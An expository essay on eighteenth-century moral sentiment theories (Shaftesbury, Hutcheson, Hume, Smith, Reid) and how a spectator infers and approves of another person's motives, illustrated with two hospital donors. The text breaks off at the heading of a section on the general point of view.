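# Moral sentiment theories and the judgement of other people's motives

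## What moral sentiment theories claim and why they judge motives

Moral sentimentalism is the family of views that moral judgement ultimately rests on sentiments, such as feelings and attitudes of gratitude, resentment and approval, and not on reason alone. Its modern history begins in Britain around 1700. The third Earl of Shaftesbury sketched the idea, the Irish-born philosopher Francis Hutcheson argued for it at length, and David Hume and Hutcheson's pupil Adam Smith gave it new foundations. All four thought that when people praise or blame an act, they are chiefly judging the motive behind it.

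Suppose two people each give £1,000 to their local hospital. One spent a month on a ward there and wants other patients to fare better. The other is bidding for the hospital's catering contract and wants the managers to think well of him. An intention is what an agent aims to do or bring about, and both donors intend the hospital to have the money. A motive is the desire or feeling that moves an agent to act. The former patient acts out of concern for patients, while the caterer acts in the hope of profit. The caterer also has a further aim, and such aims often reveal a difference in motive, though the difference may never come to light. Someone who gives year after year out of the same concern shows a character, a lasting disposition to have motives of that kind. Hume put great weight on character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he held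 that we can blame an agent for a bad act only if some enduring passion or trait caused it.

A spectator is anyone who observes and judges an agent, such as a nurse who reads both names on the donors' board. The donors can also be spectators of themselves, in imagination. If the nurse comes to share the first donor's worry about the patients, she sympathises with him in Hume and Smith's sense, because she comes to have another person's feeling. That feeling can be of any kind, including joy or anger, so sympathy here does not mean pity. Empathy is the modern word for sharing or imagining another's feeling, and this report uses it when discussing modern authors and experiments. Approbation is the eighteenth-century word for moral approval, and disapprobation is its opposite.

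### The question and the two established answers

In a section of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) called *Of the Questions which ought to be examined*, Smith said a theory of morals has to answer two questions. The first is what virtue consists in. The second is which power of the mind leads us to prefer one way of behaving to another, and to call the one right and the other wrong. A philosopher can answer the first without explaining why anybody approves of virtue. The British moralists argued about both questions, but sentimentalism arose from the dispute over the second, which initially had two answers.

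One answer was self-interest, and its best-known defenders were Thomas Hobbes and the satirist Bernard Mandeville. On this view, all desires reduce to the desire for one's own happiness, and we approve of another person's act because we think it will benefit us, perhaps indirectly. The nurse, then, would approve of a donation because she may one day need the ward.

The other answer was that reason tells us right from wrong. Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, traces the popularity of this view to the quarrel with Hobbes, who had made the laws of the state the only standard of right and wrong. Ralph Cudworth replied that if it is already right to obey the law, then right and wrong do not come from the law, and if it does not matter whether we obey it, then the law cannot create them. So the mind must have some notion of right before there are any laws, and Cudworth's side concluded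 that reason supplies this notion, just as it tells truth from falsehood. Smith thought the conclusion hasty, and says that at the height of the controversy nobody had thought of another faculty that might supply the notion.

### Shaftesbury's reflected affection

Shaftesbury proposed that we have feelings about feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lord Shaftesbury*, his *Inquiry* first appeared in 1699 in a version that John Toland published and Shaftesbury disowned. In the later text, *An Inquiry Concerning Virtue*, he begins with what makes any creature good or bad. We do not call a man bad because he carries the plague, or because he hits people during a convulsion. Nor do we call him good when only his tied hands prevent him from doing the harm he plans. An animal that is gentle only because it fears its keeper is still savage, and will show it once the fear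 has gone. Shaftesbury concludes that we judge a creature good or ill "by affection merely". "Affection" had a broader meaning then than it does now. According to Jonathan Bennett's glossary to his modernised text of Shaftesbury (2011), *An Inquiry Concerning Virtue or Merit*, it covered every attitude for or against something, including desires, likings and aversions.

So far this applies to horses and dogs as much as to people. But people can also think about affections, their own and others', and when they do, they like or dislike what they find. Pity, kindness and gratitude, once brought to mind, become "the subject of a new liking or dislike". This new liking or dislike is the reflected affection. The former patient's care for the people on the ward is an ordinary affection. When the nurse thinks about his caring and warms to it, her warmth is a reflected affection, because its object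 is his affection. Shaftesbury compares this to the way a shape or a tune pleases us as soon as we attend to it. He refuses to call a good-natured horse virtuous because it cannot reflect on its own good nature.

On this view, a person can cause serious harm without doing wrong. Shaftesbury thought that a son who aims at an enemy and by bad luck kills his own father does no wrong, but that a son who shows no concern for his father's safety does.

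Shaftesbury called this capacity a sense of right and wrong. Hutcheson thought of it as something like a separate organ of the mind, but Shaftesbury probably did not. The Online Library of Liberty's *T’was Mr. Locke that struck all fundamentals, threw all order and virtue* (2024) quotes the judgement that there is little evidence for reading Shaftesbury that way.

### Hutcheson's moral sense

Hutcheson's *Inquiry* of 1725 (mostly reprinted in Selby-Bigge's *British Moralists*) defines the moral sense as a disposition of our minds to receive agreeable or disagreeable ideas of actions when we observe them, before we form any opinion about our own gain or loss. He called it a sense because its responses do not depend on the will. As Kauppinen (2012) explains in *Sentimentalism*, we can no more choose to approve of a motive than choose to make honey taste bitter. Hutcheson did not think the sense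 brings any innate knowledge. People with no moral theory approve of kindness, just as people who know no mathematics take pleasure in a regular figure.

His case against self-interest rests on examples in which our approval of people does not match the benefit we get from them. Suppose two men do us the same service, one because he delights in our happiness and the other for his own advantage or under compulsion. We gain equally from both but feel quite differently about them. Or suppose skilled refugees settle in our country and bring manufactures that enrich nearly everyone, while in a neighbouring country public-spirited burgomasters overthrow a tyrant and found a republic that becomes our rival in trade. We admire the burgomasters, although they cost us money and the refugees enriched us. A traveller who digs up a Greek miser's hoard owes the miser more than he owes any hero of antiquity,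 but does not consider the miser a hero. Similarly, a large enough bribe may get someone to do something he thinks base, but it will not improve his opinion of it.

Selby-Bigge, writing as editor, pointed out that this kind of argument works against the satirist who says that all people are hypocrites, but not against the philosopher who grants that kindness feels unselfish and then traces the feeling to selfish motives that nobody notices. That seems right, but the limit matters more for the egoist's claim about motives than for his claim about approval. Hutcheson's examples show that approval, as people experience it, is not a calculation of advantage. They leave open where the capacity for approval came from, and they cannot prove that any given donor is as generous as he feels.

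Hutcheson argued differently against reason in the *Illustrations on the Moral Sense*, which he published with *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728). He says that when we ask for the reason for an action, we may want either an exciting reason or a justifying reason. An exciting reason is a truth about the action that moves the agent to do it. For example, the lover of luxury pursues wealth because wealth buys pleasures. A justifying reason is a truth about the action that makes us approve of it. We approve of risking one's life in a just war because it protects honest fellow-citizens or gives evidence of public spirit.

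Exciting reasons presuppose affections. A lover of luxury can say why he wants wealth but not why he wants pleasure, because a chain of ends has to stop at something he desires for itself. The fact that a hundred happy people are more than one will no more move a man without public affections than the fact that a hundred stones are more than one will move him to pile them up. By a parallel argument, justifying reasons presuppose a moral sense. Showing that an act is an effective means does not justify it, because wicked acts can be effective too. The justification must concern the end, and no truth explains why we approve of pursuing the public good unless we also have a feeling that responds to it.

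Hume later developed the same attack. Rationalists reply to both men that another kind of reasoning, practical reasoning, does settle ends, and that the argument begs the question by leaving it out. Kauppinen reports this objection but says rationalists must show that practical reasoning counts as reasoning and yields definite conclusions about what to pursue.

Hutcheson argues that the moral sense approves only of affections towards others and of acts that we take to flow from them. Even a hermit, he says, would admit that temperance serving neither God nor other people would be good only for the health. Courage with no regard to defending the innocent, righting wrongs or even one's own interest would make a man fit only for Bedlam, the London madhouse. Whoever invented the working of iron did mankind an immense service, but if he was thinking only of himself, the act was not benevolent.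 For Hutcheson, the most perfect virtue is calm benevolence, a settled desire for the happiness of others. He ranks it above particular passions such as love or pity because even a kind passion, when it grows violent, stops us from considering the whole effect of what we do.

Hutcheson differs from Shaftesbury here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), Shaftesbury's virtuous person must act because the thing is worthy, whereas Hutcheson's need only wish others well. On Hutcheson's view, the nurse has to find out whether the donor cared about the patients, while on Shaftesbury's she must also find out whether he valued his own caring, which is even harder to observe.

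Smith thought the case against reason as the source of moral approval was unanswerable, but he also rejected the idea of a special moral sense. Hutcheson had said that nobody can call the moral sense itself good or evil, any more than he can call the sense of taste sweet. On this view, a person who approved of cruelty would merely have an inconvenient constitution. Smith asks us to imagine a man cheering at a barbarous and undeserved execution. We would think him wicked, and hate him more than the tyrant who ordered it. Smith argues that we therefore do judge other people's approvals, and that we judge them by whether they agree with our own. If agreement of feeling can explain approval here, there is little need to invent a new sense to explain it elsewhere. Hume and Smith both tried to explain approval by sympathy, which everybody already knew people had.

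### Four claims under one name

Kauppinen distinguishes several claims that philosophers now call sentimentalist. Explanatory sentimentalism is the claim that sentiments fundamentally explain why we make the moral judgements we do. Judgement sentimentalism is the claim that to judge an act wrong is to have a certain feeling about it, or a belief about such feelings. Metaphysical sentimentalism is the claim that what makes an act wrong has to do with the feelings it causes or deserves. Epistemic sentimentalism is about justification, and holds that feelings are a basic source of moral knowledge. A person can accept any one of these and deny the others. The eighteenth-century writers were mainly concerned with the explanatory claim, which is also the one that matters here, because a spectator who glimpses someone's conduct and reaches a verdict on his motive does so through a process in the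 spectator's own mind.

Psychologists have tested the explanatory claim, with mixed results. In an experiment that Kauppinen describes, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an arbitrary word such as "often". Their subjects then found something morally suspicious in innocent acts when the description contained the word. Joshua May has objected that such stray emotions have only minor effects, and that judgements depend on features like whether the agent acted intentionally, which suggests quick, unconscious reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reply seems right. Like Hume, a sentimentalist can accept that people first reason about the facts, including facts about the agent, and still hold that there is no moral judgement until a feeling follows.

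### The motive that nobody sees

That division of labour creates a difficulty, which Hutcheson's own analysis reveals. In the *Illustrations* he separates an observer's idea of an action into parts. The observer sees a bodily movement and works out, often by argument, whom it will help or hurt. The observer then forms an opinion of the agent's affections, which Hutcheson describes as "concluded by our Reason". Approval or disapproval arises only after that, depending on whether the observer takes the affections to be kind, deficient or malicious.

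The moral sense responds to an opinion about the motive rather than to the motive itself, so approval based on a false opinion feels exactly like deserved approval. Shaftesbury had already noticed the case of a man who esteems another for a virtue that the other only fakes. The impostor keeps the esteem, but Shaftesbury held that the admirer is not corrupt, because a mistake of fact is not a sign of bad affection.

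Hutcheson thought that when our actions are really kind and useful, observers are more likely to judge our intentions truly than falsely. But he also admitted in his *Inquiry* that people usually cannot know how far others act from benevolence and how far from self-love. These two claims are only just compatible. The nurse may be right that the former patient cares about the ward without knowing how much he also enjoys seeing his name on the board.

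She has in front of her two names with the same sum beside each. If the moral quality of a gift lies in its motive, her approval must rest either on inferring the motive from what the donors do, as Hume does when he treats actions as signs of character, or on imagining herself in their place, as Smith's spectator does.

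## Inferring a motive from what a person does

Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, at first thought that an observer could calculate how benevolent an agent was. The title page of the first edition promised an attempt "to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality", and the calculation comes in the third section of the second treatise. It starts from the idea that the good a person does for others depends on two things together: how much he wants to do good and how much he is able to do. If M is the amount of public good he produces, B his benevolence and A his ability, then

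M = B × A, and so B = M/A.

Two people who do equal good may therefore be unequally benevolent. The one who had less to do it with has shown more benevolence.

Most acts have mixed motives, though, and Hutcheson treats self-love as a second force that sometimes helps benevolence and sometimes opposes it. Let S stand for self-love and I for the private good, or interest, that the agent pursues for himself, so that I = S × A. When both forces push the same way,

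M = (B + S) × A = BA + I, and so B = (M − I)/A.

The observer has to subtract the part of the good that self-love accounts for. When self-love opposes the act, the observer adds I instead of subtracting it, so B = (M + I)/A, where I is now the advantage the agent could have had by not acting.

Suppose that the two hospital donors each do 60 units of good with their £1,000. The caterer wants the contract, but in this version he also cares about the patients, and he is much poorer than the former patient. The former patient is well off and wants nothing for himself. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the nurse has misjudged the caterer.

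| Donor | Public good (M) | Ability (A) | Private good sought (I) | Benevolence (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterer | 60 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Former patient | 60 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Caterer, if he hoped for more | 60 | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| Caterer, if he was richer than he looked | 60 | 20 | 20 | 2 |

On the first two rows, the caterer is twice as benevolent as the man with the purer motive, which may be right, since £1,000 is a lot of money to the caterer. But the calculation uses figures the nurse does not have. She knows the size of the gift and can find out roughly what the hospital did with it, which gives her an estimate of M. She can only guess at A, because the donors' board does not list a donor's debts and dependants.

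The nurse is least able to estimate I. Hutcheson says that an advantage the agent did not intend takes nothing away from the merit of the act, and that an intended advantage counts against him only if, without it, he would not have acted or would have done less good. I is therefore not the profit the caterer eventually makes, and to find it the nurse would have to know what he would have given if there had been no contract to win. If he hoped for more than 40 units, he ranks below the former patient.

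Hutcheson says that his sixth axiom, the one about self-love, gives only "the external Marks by which Men must judge", because they cannot look into one another's hearts. Someone may be benevolent enough to overcome any difficulty and never meet one. He is then as virtuous as a person who has struggled, but has given others less proof of it.

Hutcheson removed the algebra from the fourth edition (1738), explaining in the preface that some mathematical expressions had "appear'd useless, and were disagreeable to some Readers", but he kept the rule in words. In the text of the fourth edition at Faded Page (2010), virtue still varies directly with the good produced and inversely with the agent's abilities, and the reader must still deduct the interest. The text still refers to the sixth axiom, although only four are left.

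Ten years later the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in *An Essay on Quantity* (1748) that such calculations could not work, because mathematics applies only to what we can measure, and many things have degrees without having a measure. A patient can say that his pain is worse than yesterday, but not that it is worse by a fifth. We cannot measure speed directly either, but we can measure how far a body travels in a given time. To measure benevolence, we would need each degree of it to correspond to a definite amount of something we can measure. Until someone finds such a thing, Reid says, calculating virtue is only "to ring Changes upon Words".

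Reid is right about the numbers, but part of Hutcheson's rule still holds without them. If two people do the same good and neither has anything to gain, the one with less ability has shown more benevolence, and that comparison needs only the ideas of more and less. The case of the two donors is harder because the caterer's small means count in his favour and his hopes of profit count against him, and without units nobody can say which matters more.

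### Actions as signs

In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume says that when we praise an action we consider only the motive that produced it. "The external performance has no merit," he writes. We have to look within the person for the moral quality, but we cannot do this directly, so we treat actions as signs of motives.

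He supports this with a case in which the sign misleads us. We blame a man for failing to do something that a decent person in his situation would have done. Then we learn that he had the right motive, but that circumstances we did not know about stopped him. We withdraw the blame and think as well of him as if he had done it. If we valued the act itself, this discovery would make no difference, because he still has not done it.

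An action can also be a sign of something more lasting than a momentary motive. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume says that an action is virtuous or vicious only as a sign of some durable quality of mind, and that we should never consider a single action by itself when asking where morals come from. His reason, given earlier in the *Treatise* in *The same subject continu'd*, is that actions are "temporary and perishing". We go on praising or blaming a person after an act is over only because it came from something in him that remains.

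Hume thinks this explains the excuses people accept. We do not blame people for harm they do in ignorance or by accident, because the cause ends with the act. We blame them less for what they do in haste than for what they plan, because a hasty temper operates only now and then and does not affect the whole character. Repentance, especially when the person visibly reforms, removes the blame for a crime because the crime is no longer evidence of his character.

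The nurse therefore has to infer the donor's motive from the gift, and then the donor's character from that motive. The second inference needs more evidence, since a stingy man may give generously once after a bad fright. Hutcheson also thought that we should judge a person's character by their settled disposition rather than by occasional outbursts, kind or unkind.

### Why Hume thinks the inference is sound

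We can reliably infer a person's motive from an act only if motives are regularly connected with actions. Hume argues in *Of liberty and necessity* that this connection is as regular as any in physics. We say that one billiard ball must move when another strikes it because we have always seen the one event follow the other, and our minds have learned to pass from the first to the second. We do not perceive any force that compels the ball to move. Hume thinks necessity consists only of this constant union and the inference we draw from it, and he finds both in human conduct.

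Hume's best example is a prisoner with no money and no influence. The man sees that he cannot escape as clearly from the gaoler's character as from the walls, and he would rather work on the stone and the iron bars than try to change the gaoler's mind. On the way to the scaffold he foresees his death as a single chain of events in which the guards refuse to release him, the executioner acts and the axe falls. He is as sure of the human choices in this chain as he is of the physical events.

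People sometimes surprise us, but Hume answers that objects do too, and that we treat both in the same way. We weigh the exceptions against the rule and lower our confidence accordingly. If the nurse has known ten contractors who gave to the hospital while bidding for work, and eight of them stopped once the bidding was over, she will expect an eleventh to stop, though less firmly than if all ten had. We also assume that an exception has a hidden cause. When a clock stops, a peasant will say that it often goes wrong, but a clockmaker looks for the grain of dust. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, the later version of this argument, in his first *Enquiry*, Hume gives the example of an obliging person who answers peevishly because he has toothache or has missed his dinner.

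This is a good defence of predicting what people will do, but most of Hume's examples infer actions from motives or character, while moral judgement has to infer motives or character from actions. Even if the same motive always produced the same action, the same action could still come from several motives. The prisoner may not know whether loyalty, fear of punishment or dislike of him keeps his guards at their posts, but he can still be certain that they will not let him go. Someone deciding whether to admire the guards would need to know their motive.

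Hume writes in the *Enquiry* that long experience lets us infer people's motives from their actions, expressions and even gestures, and then use what we know of their motives to interpret their actions. This fairly describes how we come to understand people we know well. It works because each new act narrows the range of motives that could explain everything we have seen them do. When we have seen a stranger act only once, many motives could still explain the act.

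Another difficulty is how we learn which motives go with which actions. We learn that fire burns by observing both the fire and the burn, but nobody observes another person's motive alongside the action. Hume himself says that we perceive only the causes or effects of another person's passion and infer the passion from them. It seems to follow that each of us must learn the connection partly from our own case, and then assume that other people are like us. Hume makes this assumption openly when he says that the minds of all men are similar in their feelings and operations. If the inference depends on this assumption, it is less reliable the more the agent differs from the person judging him.

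### The repaid loan

If an action is good only as a sign of a good motive, then what is the motive? An obvious answer is that a good person does the right thing because it is right. Hume argues that this cannot be the whole story. The argument has four steps:

1. An action is virtuous only because a virtuous motive produced it.
2. Nobody can act out of regard for an action's virtue unless the action is already virtuous.
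3. So some virtuous motive must already have made it virtuous.
4. That motive cannot be regard for the action's virtue, because such regard depends on it.

For many virtues, the earlier motive is easy to find. We blame a father for neglecting his child because the neglect shows a lack of natural affection. Parents can look after their children from duty, but they would have no such duty if affection for one's children were not already a virtue.

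Repaying a loan is a harder case. Suppose a lender asks a man to repay an overdue loan. The man may say he should pay because he cares about honesty, and Hume accepts this as a perfectly good answer from someone who grew up in a civilised society. But it does not explain what made repayment honest in the first place. The honesty cannot lie in the outward act of handing over money, so it must lie in the motive, and by the argument above the original motive cannot have been a regard for honesty.

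Hume considers three other motives for repaying a loan. He rejects the first, self-interest (including concern for one's reputation), because the obligation would then end whenever repayment stopped being in the borrower's interest. He adds that self-love, left to itself, is the source of all injustice.

The second possible motive is concern for the public interest. Hume replies that the public interest is connected with the rules of property only after people have set up those rules by convention. Also, a lender who wants to hide his wealth may insist that the loan and repayment stay secret. The public then has no stake in the repayment, but the borrower still owes the money. Finally, people who pay their debts rarely think about anything so remote as the public interest.

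The third possible motive is kindness towards the lender. But the borrower would still owe the money if the lender were his enemy, a miser who would never use it, or a debauchee whom it would harm, or if the borrower's own family were in need. Hume concludes that justice has no natural motive of its own, and that our sense of it arises from education and human conventions.

Ian Cruise, in *Hume's Justice and the Problem of the Missing Motive*, argues that the circle is really a regress. On Hume's view, to call repayment virtuous is to say that it would be virtuous if done from a certain motive. A borrower who repays out of regard for the virtue of repaying is therefore responding to a fact about some further motive. If that motive is also regard for the virtue of repaying, it refers to yet another motive, and so on, without ever explaining what made repayment virtuous. The same problem arises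 if the borrower merely believes that repaying is virtuous, because that belief also refers to an unspecified motive. Cruise concludes that regard for virtue cannot be the motive that makes actions virtuous to begin with, though acting from it may still be virtuous.

Cruise's title refers to a further problem. Hume never clearly says what motivates the just person, even after the conventions exist, and scholars have proposed several candidates. A spectator who sees a man repay a debt takes it as a sign of honesty, but Hume has not told her exactly what state of mind honesty is. Fear of the courts, concern for his credit or affection for the lender would also have led the man to pay.

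Reid rejected the first step of the argument. In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he says that "good" has one meaning when we apply it to an action in the abstract and another when we apply it to the person who does it. An action is good in the abstract if it is what people ought to do when they have the power and opportunity, and can see that they ought to. A person is good if he tries to find out what he ought to do and then does it.

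Reid imagines three rescues of an innocent captive. In the first, mice gnaw through the ropes. In the second, a malicious man frees the captive to make him suffer worse. In the third, a humane man frees him at some risk to himself. The abstract action is the same each time, but only the humane man deserves praise. If this is right, there is no circle, because repaying a debt is already the right thing to do, whatever anyone's motive, and the borrower can earn merit by repaying it for that reason. Reid adds that a judge acts most virtuously when he puts aside every motive except justice and a good conscience.

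Hume and Reid disagree about whether a kind of action can be right independently of any motive. Reid's example of the judge is strong, and most people would probably say that the borrower ought to repay the loan however he feels about it. Hume can reply that Reid has not explained where this "ought" comes from, which Hume's account of conventions is meant to explain. The spectator's task is no easier on Reid's view, because she has to discover whether the borrower believed that he was doing right, and beliefs are as hidden as motives.

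### Acting from duty without the motive

Hume admits that people sometimes act purely from a sense of duty. His explanation is that when a good motive is common among people, a person who finds he lacks it may dislike himself for it. He may then do what the motive would have led him to do, either to acquire it through practice or to hide the lack from himself. A man who feels no gratitude can still take pleasure in doing grateful things and think he has done his duty.

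Hume brings this in to answer an objection, but it also makes actions less reliable signs of motives. Suppose the former patient feels nothing for the people on the ward, knows that he ought to, and gives £1,000 for that reason. His name appears on the board exactly as it would if he cared. Similarly, a father who feels no affection for his child may look after him conscientiously from a sense of duty, so there is no neglect to reveal the missing affection. The more conscientious people are, the less we can infer about their other feelings from their good actions.

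The action still shows that the man cares about doing his duty, and it would be harsh to say that this deserves no approval. But the nurse who praises him for his kindness has praised him for the wrong thing. She may not notice because, according to Hume, we begin by treating actions as signs of motives, but then from habit we focus on the actions and partly forget the motives.

### When the signs run out

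When an act fits several motives, an observer can look for a situation in which those motives would lead to different behaviour. If the caterer gives again after the contract has gone to somebody else, or gives anonymously, profit becomes a poorer explanation. The observer then comes close to answering Hutcheson's question about what the man would have done with nothing to gain. This also supports Hume's insistence on durable character, since a long record is likely to include some situations of this kind.

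An observer may never see a situation in which two motives would lead a person to act differently, and for some motives such situations are rare. A donor who cares about a hospital ward and also enjoys being thanked will usually be thanked, so the observer rarely sees whether he would give without thanks. Even when she can show that both motives are present, she can seldom tell from what she sees how much of the gift each one explains.

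Disguise is harder to deal with, because an impostor can exploit the same regularities that the observer relies on. If the caterer knows that people trust a donor who keeps giving after he has lost a contract, he can make one more gift to improve his chances in the next round of bids. The nurse can't detect this from her own feelings, since on Hutcheson's view, as the Online Library of Liberty's *Hutcheson and the Passions* notes, she approves of the benevolence she perceives, whether or not it is real. She can correct her judgement only with better evidence about the man.

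Hume was confident that experience teaches people to infer motives. He says in the *Enquiry* that someone who has lived long and dealt with many people is no longer deceived by pretexts, and hardly expects perfect disinterestedness from anyone. He also says that actions are better evidence of character than words or even wishes, which is sensible, since it is usually easier to say a kind thing than to do one. Yet he mostly describes a general suspicion. The nurse can learn from it that many donors want something in return, but not which ones, and if she applies it to everybody she will be unfair to the former patient.

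The hardest case is the person who never gets a chance to act. Hume writes that "Virtue in rags is still virtue", and that we go on loving a good man in a dungeon or a desert, where he can do nothing for anyone. He compares this to our pleasure in a well-designed house that nobody will ever live in. In both cases, he says, the imagination passes easily from a cause to its usual effect, even when something needed to produce that effect is missing. Hutcheson also holds that a failed attempt to do good can be as admirable as a successful one.

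This explains why we would admire the prisoner if we knew his character, but not how we could know it. In Hutcheson's formula, if a man's ability is zero, M = B × 0, so the good he does is zero however benevolent he is. An observer who tried to work back to his benevolence would have to divide zero by zero, which has no answer.

In practice we judge people who can no longer act by what they did before, by what they say and by what their friends tell us. Hume allows all of this as evidence, though he ranks words below actions. A prisoner who had a long public life may leave us in little doubt about his character. A prisoner with no known past may still be a good man, but we have almost nothing from which to infer it.

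## Hume on how another's feeling becomes ours and turns into approval

Suppose the nurse has correctly worked out that the former patient gave his £1,000 because he cares about the people on the ward. This belief alone is not approval, because for Hume approval is a feeling, and a belief cannot produce it by itself. His explanation of this feeling begins with sympathy, which he describes in *Of the love of fame*, a section of the *Treatise*, as our tendency to receive other people's feelings "by communication", even when they are contrary to our own. A cheerful face makes him serene, he says, and an angry or sorrowful one suddenly dampens his mood. He thinks he owes more of his hatred, courage and melancholy to the people around him than to his own temperament.

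### From a sign to a feeling

Hume divides everything in the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are our lively, first-hand perceptions, such as the pain of a toothache. Ideas are the fainter copies we have when we think about such things afterwards. In *Division of the Subject*, Hume counts the passions as impressions too, but calls them secondary because they arise from earlier pains and pleasures or from ideas of them. An impression and its idea have the same content and differ only in force and liveliness, so the idea of fear would become fear if something made it lively enough.

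For Hume, the process starts when we notice a cause or an effect of another person's feeling. He imagines being present at a terrible surgical operation, which in his day was done without anaesthetic. Before it begins, he sees the assistants prepare the instruments, lay out the bandages and heat the irons. These things cause fear, and his mind passes from the cause to its usual effect. He also sees anxiety in the faces of the patient and the assistants, and his mind passes from that effect back to its cause. Both give him an idea of the patient's terror, and he then feels pity and terror himself, although he is not the one being operated on.

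Inference explains how he gets the idea, but not why he feels the terror. Hume explains the feeling by a general principle of his psychology, that a lively perception passes on some of its liveliness to whatever the mind connects with it. He thinks our liveliest perception is the impression we have of ourselves, which is always with us. So the more closely we connect another person with ourselves, the livelier our idea of that person's passion becomes.

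Hume thinks another person's feeling becomes ours through three relations between us. Resemblance contributes most, because all human beings have the same kinds of passion, and a shared character, country or language makes the transfer easier. Closeness matters because the feelings of people far away have little influence on us. Causation matters because we infer the other person's passion from its causes or effects, and so become convinced that they really have it. Hume also treats family ties as a kind of causation, and thinks acquaintance works in much the same way through habit.

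As evidence, he describes men of good family who have become poor and prefer to do humble work among strangers. Their relations, now far away, and their new neighbours, who are not related to them, both look down on them. Hume says the contempt would hurt more if it came from people who were both relations and neighbours, because the same people would then be connected to the sufferer in both ways. The example fits his theory, but other things could explain it. Hume himself adds that such a man hides his birth, so his new neighbours do not know how far he has fallen.

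The supposed impression of the self is the weakest part of the mechanism. Bohlin (2009), in *Sympathy, Understanding, and Hermeneutics in Hume's Treatise*, points out that Hume denied in the first book of the *Treatise* that we are constantly aware of one. Hume could reply that he now means something more modest, since he describes the self, when discussing pride, as a succession of related ideas and impressions that we remember and are conscious of. But it is hard to see why a succession that includes many dull moments should be livelier than anything else in the mind.

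Bohlin also asks why the self does not enliven every idea we connect with it, so that just thinking about a friend's house would make us see it. Hume's answer is that passions depend more than other impressions on what goes on inside the mind, so the imagination can produce them more easily. People can make themselves ill by thinking about an illness often enough, and they can frighten themselves with much less effort.

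### Why minds have to be alike

Sympathy depends on the same two premises as Hume's account of inference, one of which is that we know another person's passion only by its causes or effects. The nurse therefore cannot learn more about the donor's motive through sympathy than she can infer from signs. If the caterer visits the ward and pretends to be moved, the nurse will come to share a feeling he does not have.

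The other premise is that human minds are alike. Hume compares them to strings wound to the same tension, so that the motion of one passes to the rest. This likeness helps turn the idea into a feeling, and it also helps us form the idea in the first place. Waldow makes the second point in *A Conversation between Annette Baier and Anik Waldow* (Baier and Waldow, 2008), which explains that Hume holds that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, and that passions are simple. Someone who had never been afraid could therefore form no idea of the patient's fear. Waldow adds that the copy does not have to be exact. A man cannot know what childbirth feels like, but he can represent the pain by an idea of some pain he has had.

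Baier doubts that we learn what expressions mean by observing ourselves, since we seldom see our own frowns. She thinks we learn what a frown means by asking someone who is frowning, or from stories and picture books. This is surely true of many expressions, and it means the inference depends less on one's own case than Waldow suggests. But a child who hears that a frown means displeasure can understand this only if she has felt displeasure, so learning from others also requires some likeness between minds.

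If the spectator is less like the other person than she supposes, sympathy may still produce a feeling, but the wrong one. Bohlin mentions a Zen monk who has trained himself to be insensitive to pain. A spectator watching the surgeon prepare to operate on him would feel terror while the monk felt none, and she could not tell from her terror that she was mistaken. She could correct the mistake if she knew about the monk's training, but she would then be relying on that knowledge and not on her own reaction.

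Bohlin discusses an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If someone tried to predict how a bridge would behave in a high wind by imagining being the bridge, only a knowledge of engineering could show whether the prediction was any good. Dennett thinks that imagining oneself as another person likewise needs support from general laws about how people react. Bohlin replies that the observer needs to know only that the two minds are similar enough to react in the same way, not how either of them works. He thinks Hume supplies a rough test of this similarity by listing the things that separate one person's point of view from another's, such as self-interest, distance, friendship and nationality. This is a fair reply when both minds are human and the differences between them are familiar, but it assumes that they are broadly alike, which Hume's list cannot show.

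If an agent's mind were entirely unlike ours, we could still predict its actions by noticing what usually came before and after them. But we could not sympathize with the agent, because we could not form an idea of its passions by copying our own, and there would be little resemblance to make such an idea lively. Hume does not, however, think that approval comes mainly from sympathy with the agent's motive.

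### Whose feelings produce approval

When the nurse approves of the former patient, her pleasure comes mainly from the people his character helps. She takes the gift as a sign of generosity and thinks of what a generous man usually does for the people around him. She shares their pleasure by sympathy, which makes the thought of his character pleasant to her. She judges his character as his motive reveals it, but she can approve of it without feeling his concern for the patients. Smith disagrees, because his spectator imagines being in the donor's place.

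Hume starts with justice. We approve of just people in distant countries and past ages, though their justice does us no good, and Hume thinks we approve of justice only because it benefits society. The good of strangers can please us only through sympathy, so he concludes that this approval comes from sympathy. He then argues that if sympathy is enough to explain our approval of justice, we should not invent another cause for our approval of generosity, which also benefits people. Sympathy explains our approval of generosity even better. Each generous act helps a particular person, whereas a single just verdict may take money from a poor man and give it to a rich one, so that only the whole system of justice does good. Particular people affect the imagination more easily than society as a whole does.

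Hume says we approve of qualities that are useful or immediately agreeable, either to others or to the person who has them. He describes a stranger whose main recommendation is his skill in business, which has got him out of great difficulties. Hume esteems him at once and would rather do a favour for him than for an equally good but less capable man. Hume has no stake in the stranger's success, so he concludes that it pleases him only through sympathy. The caterer can therefore earn some esteem for his shrewdness even if his gift earns him none for generosity. Here the spectator sympathises with the agent as the person who benefits from the quality, not because she shares his motive.

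A comfortable house or a fertile field also pleases us through sympathy with the people who own or use it, but we do not call it virtuous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains that Hume takes moral approval to be a distinct kind of pleasure, which we feel only towards persons. However much good a field does, our pleasure is moral approval only when its object is a quality of someone's mind. The nurse therefore still has to infer a quality of the giver's mind from the gift, however well she understands what the money did for the patients.

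It is less clear how fully she must share the patients' feelings. Waldow observes that nobody can have the emotions of fifty people at once, and suggests that moral approval needs only ideas of what they feel. Baier finds this plausible for moral approval, but not for sympathy between individuals, since a torturer can have a clear idea of his victim's pain without sympathy. Hume's view seems to lie between the two. He writes that sentiments must "touch the heart" to control our passions, but that they can influence our taste without going beyond the imagination. A badly planned house displeases him on the owner's behalf, although he would not give a shilling to rebuild it. The nurse may likewise approve of the donor because of a faint pleasure that would not move her to give money herself.

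### The general point of view

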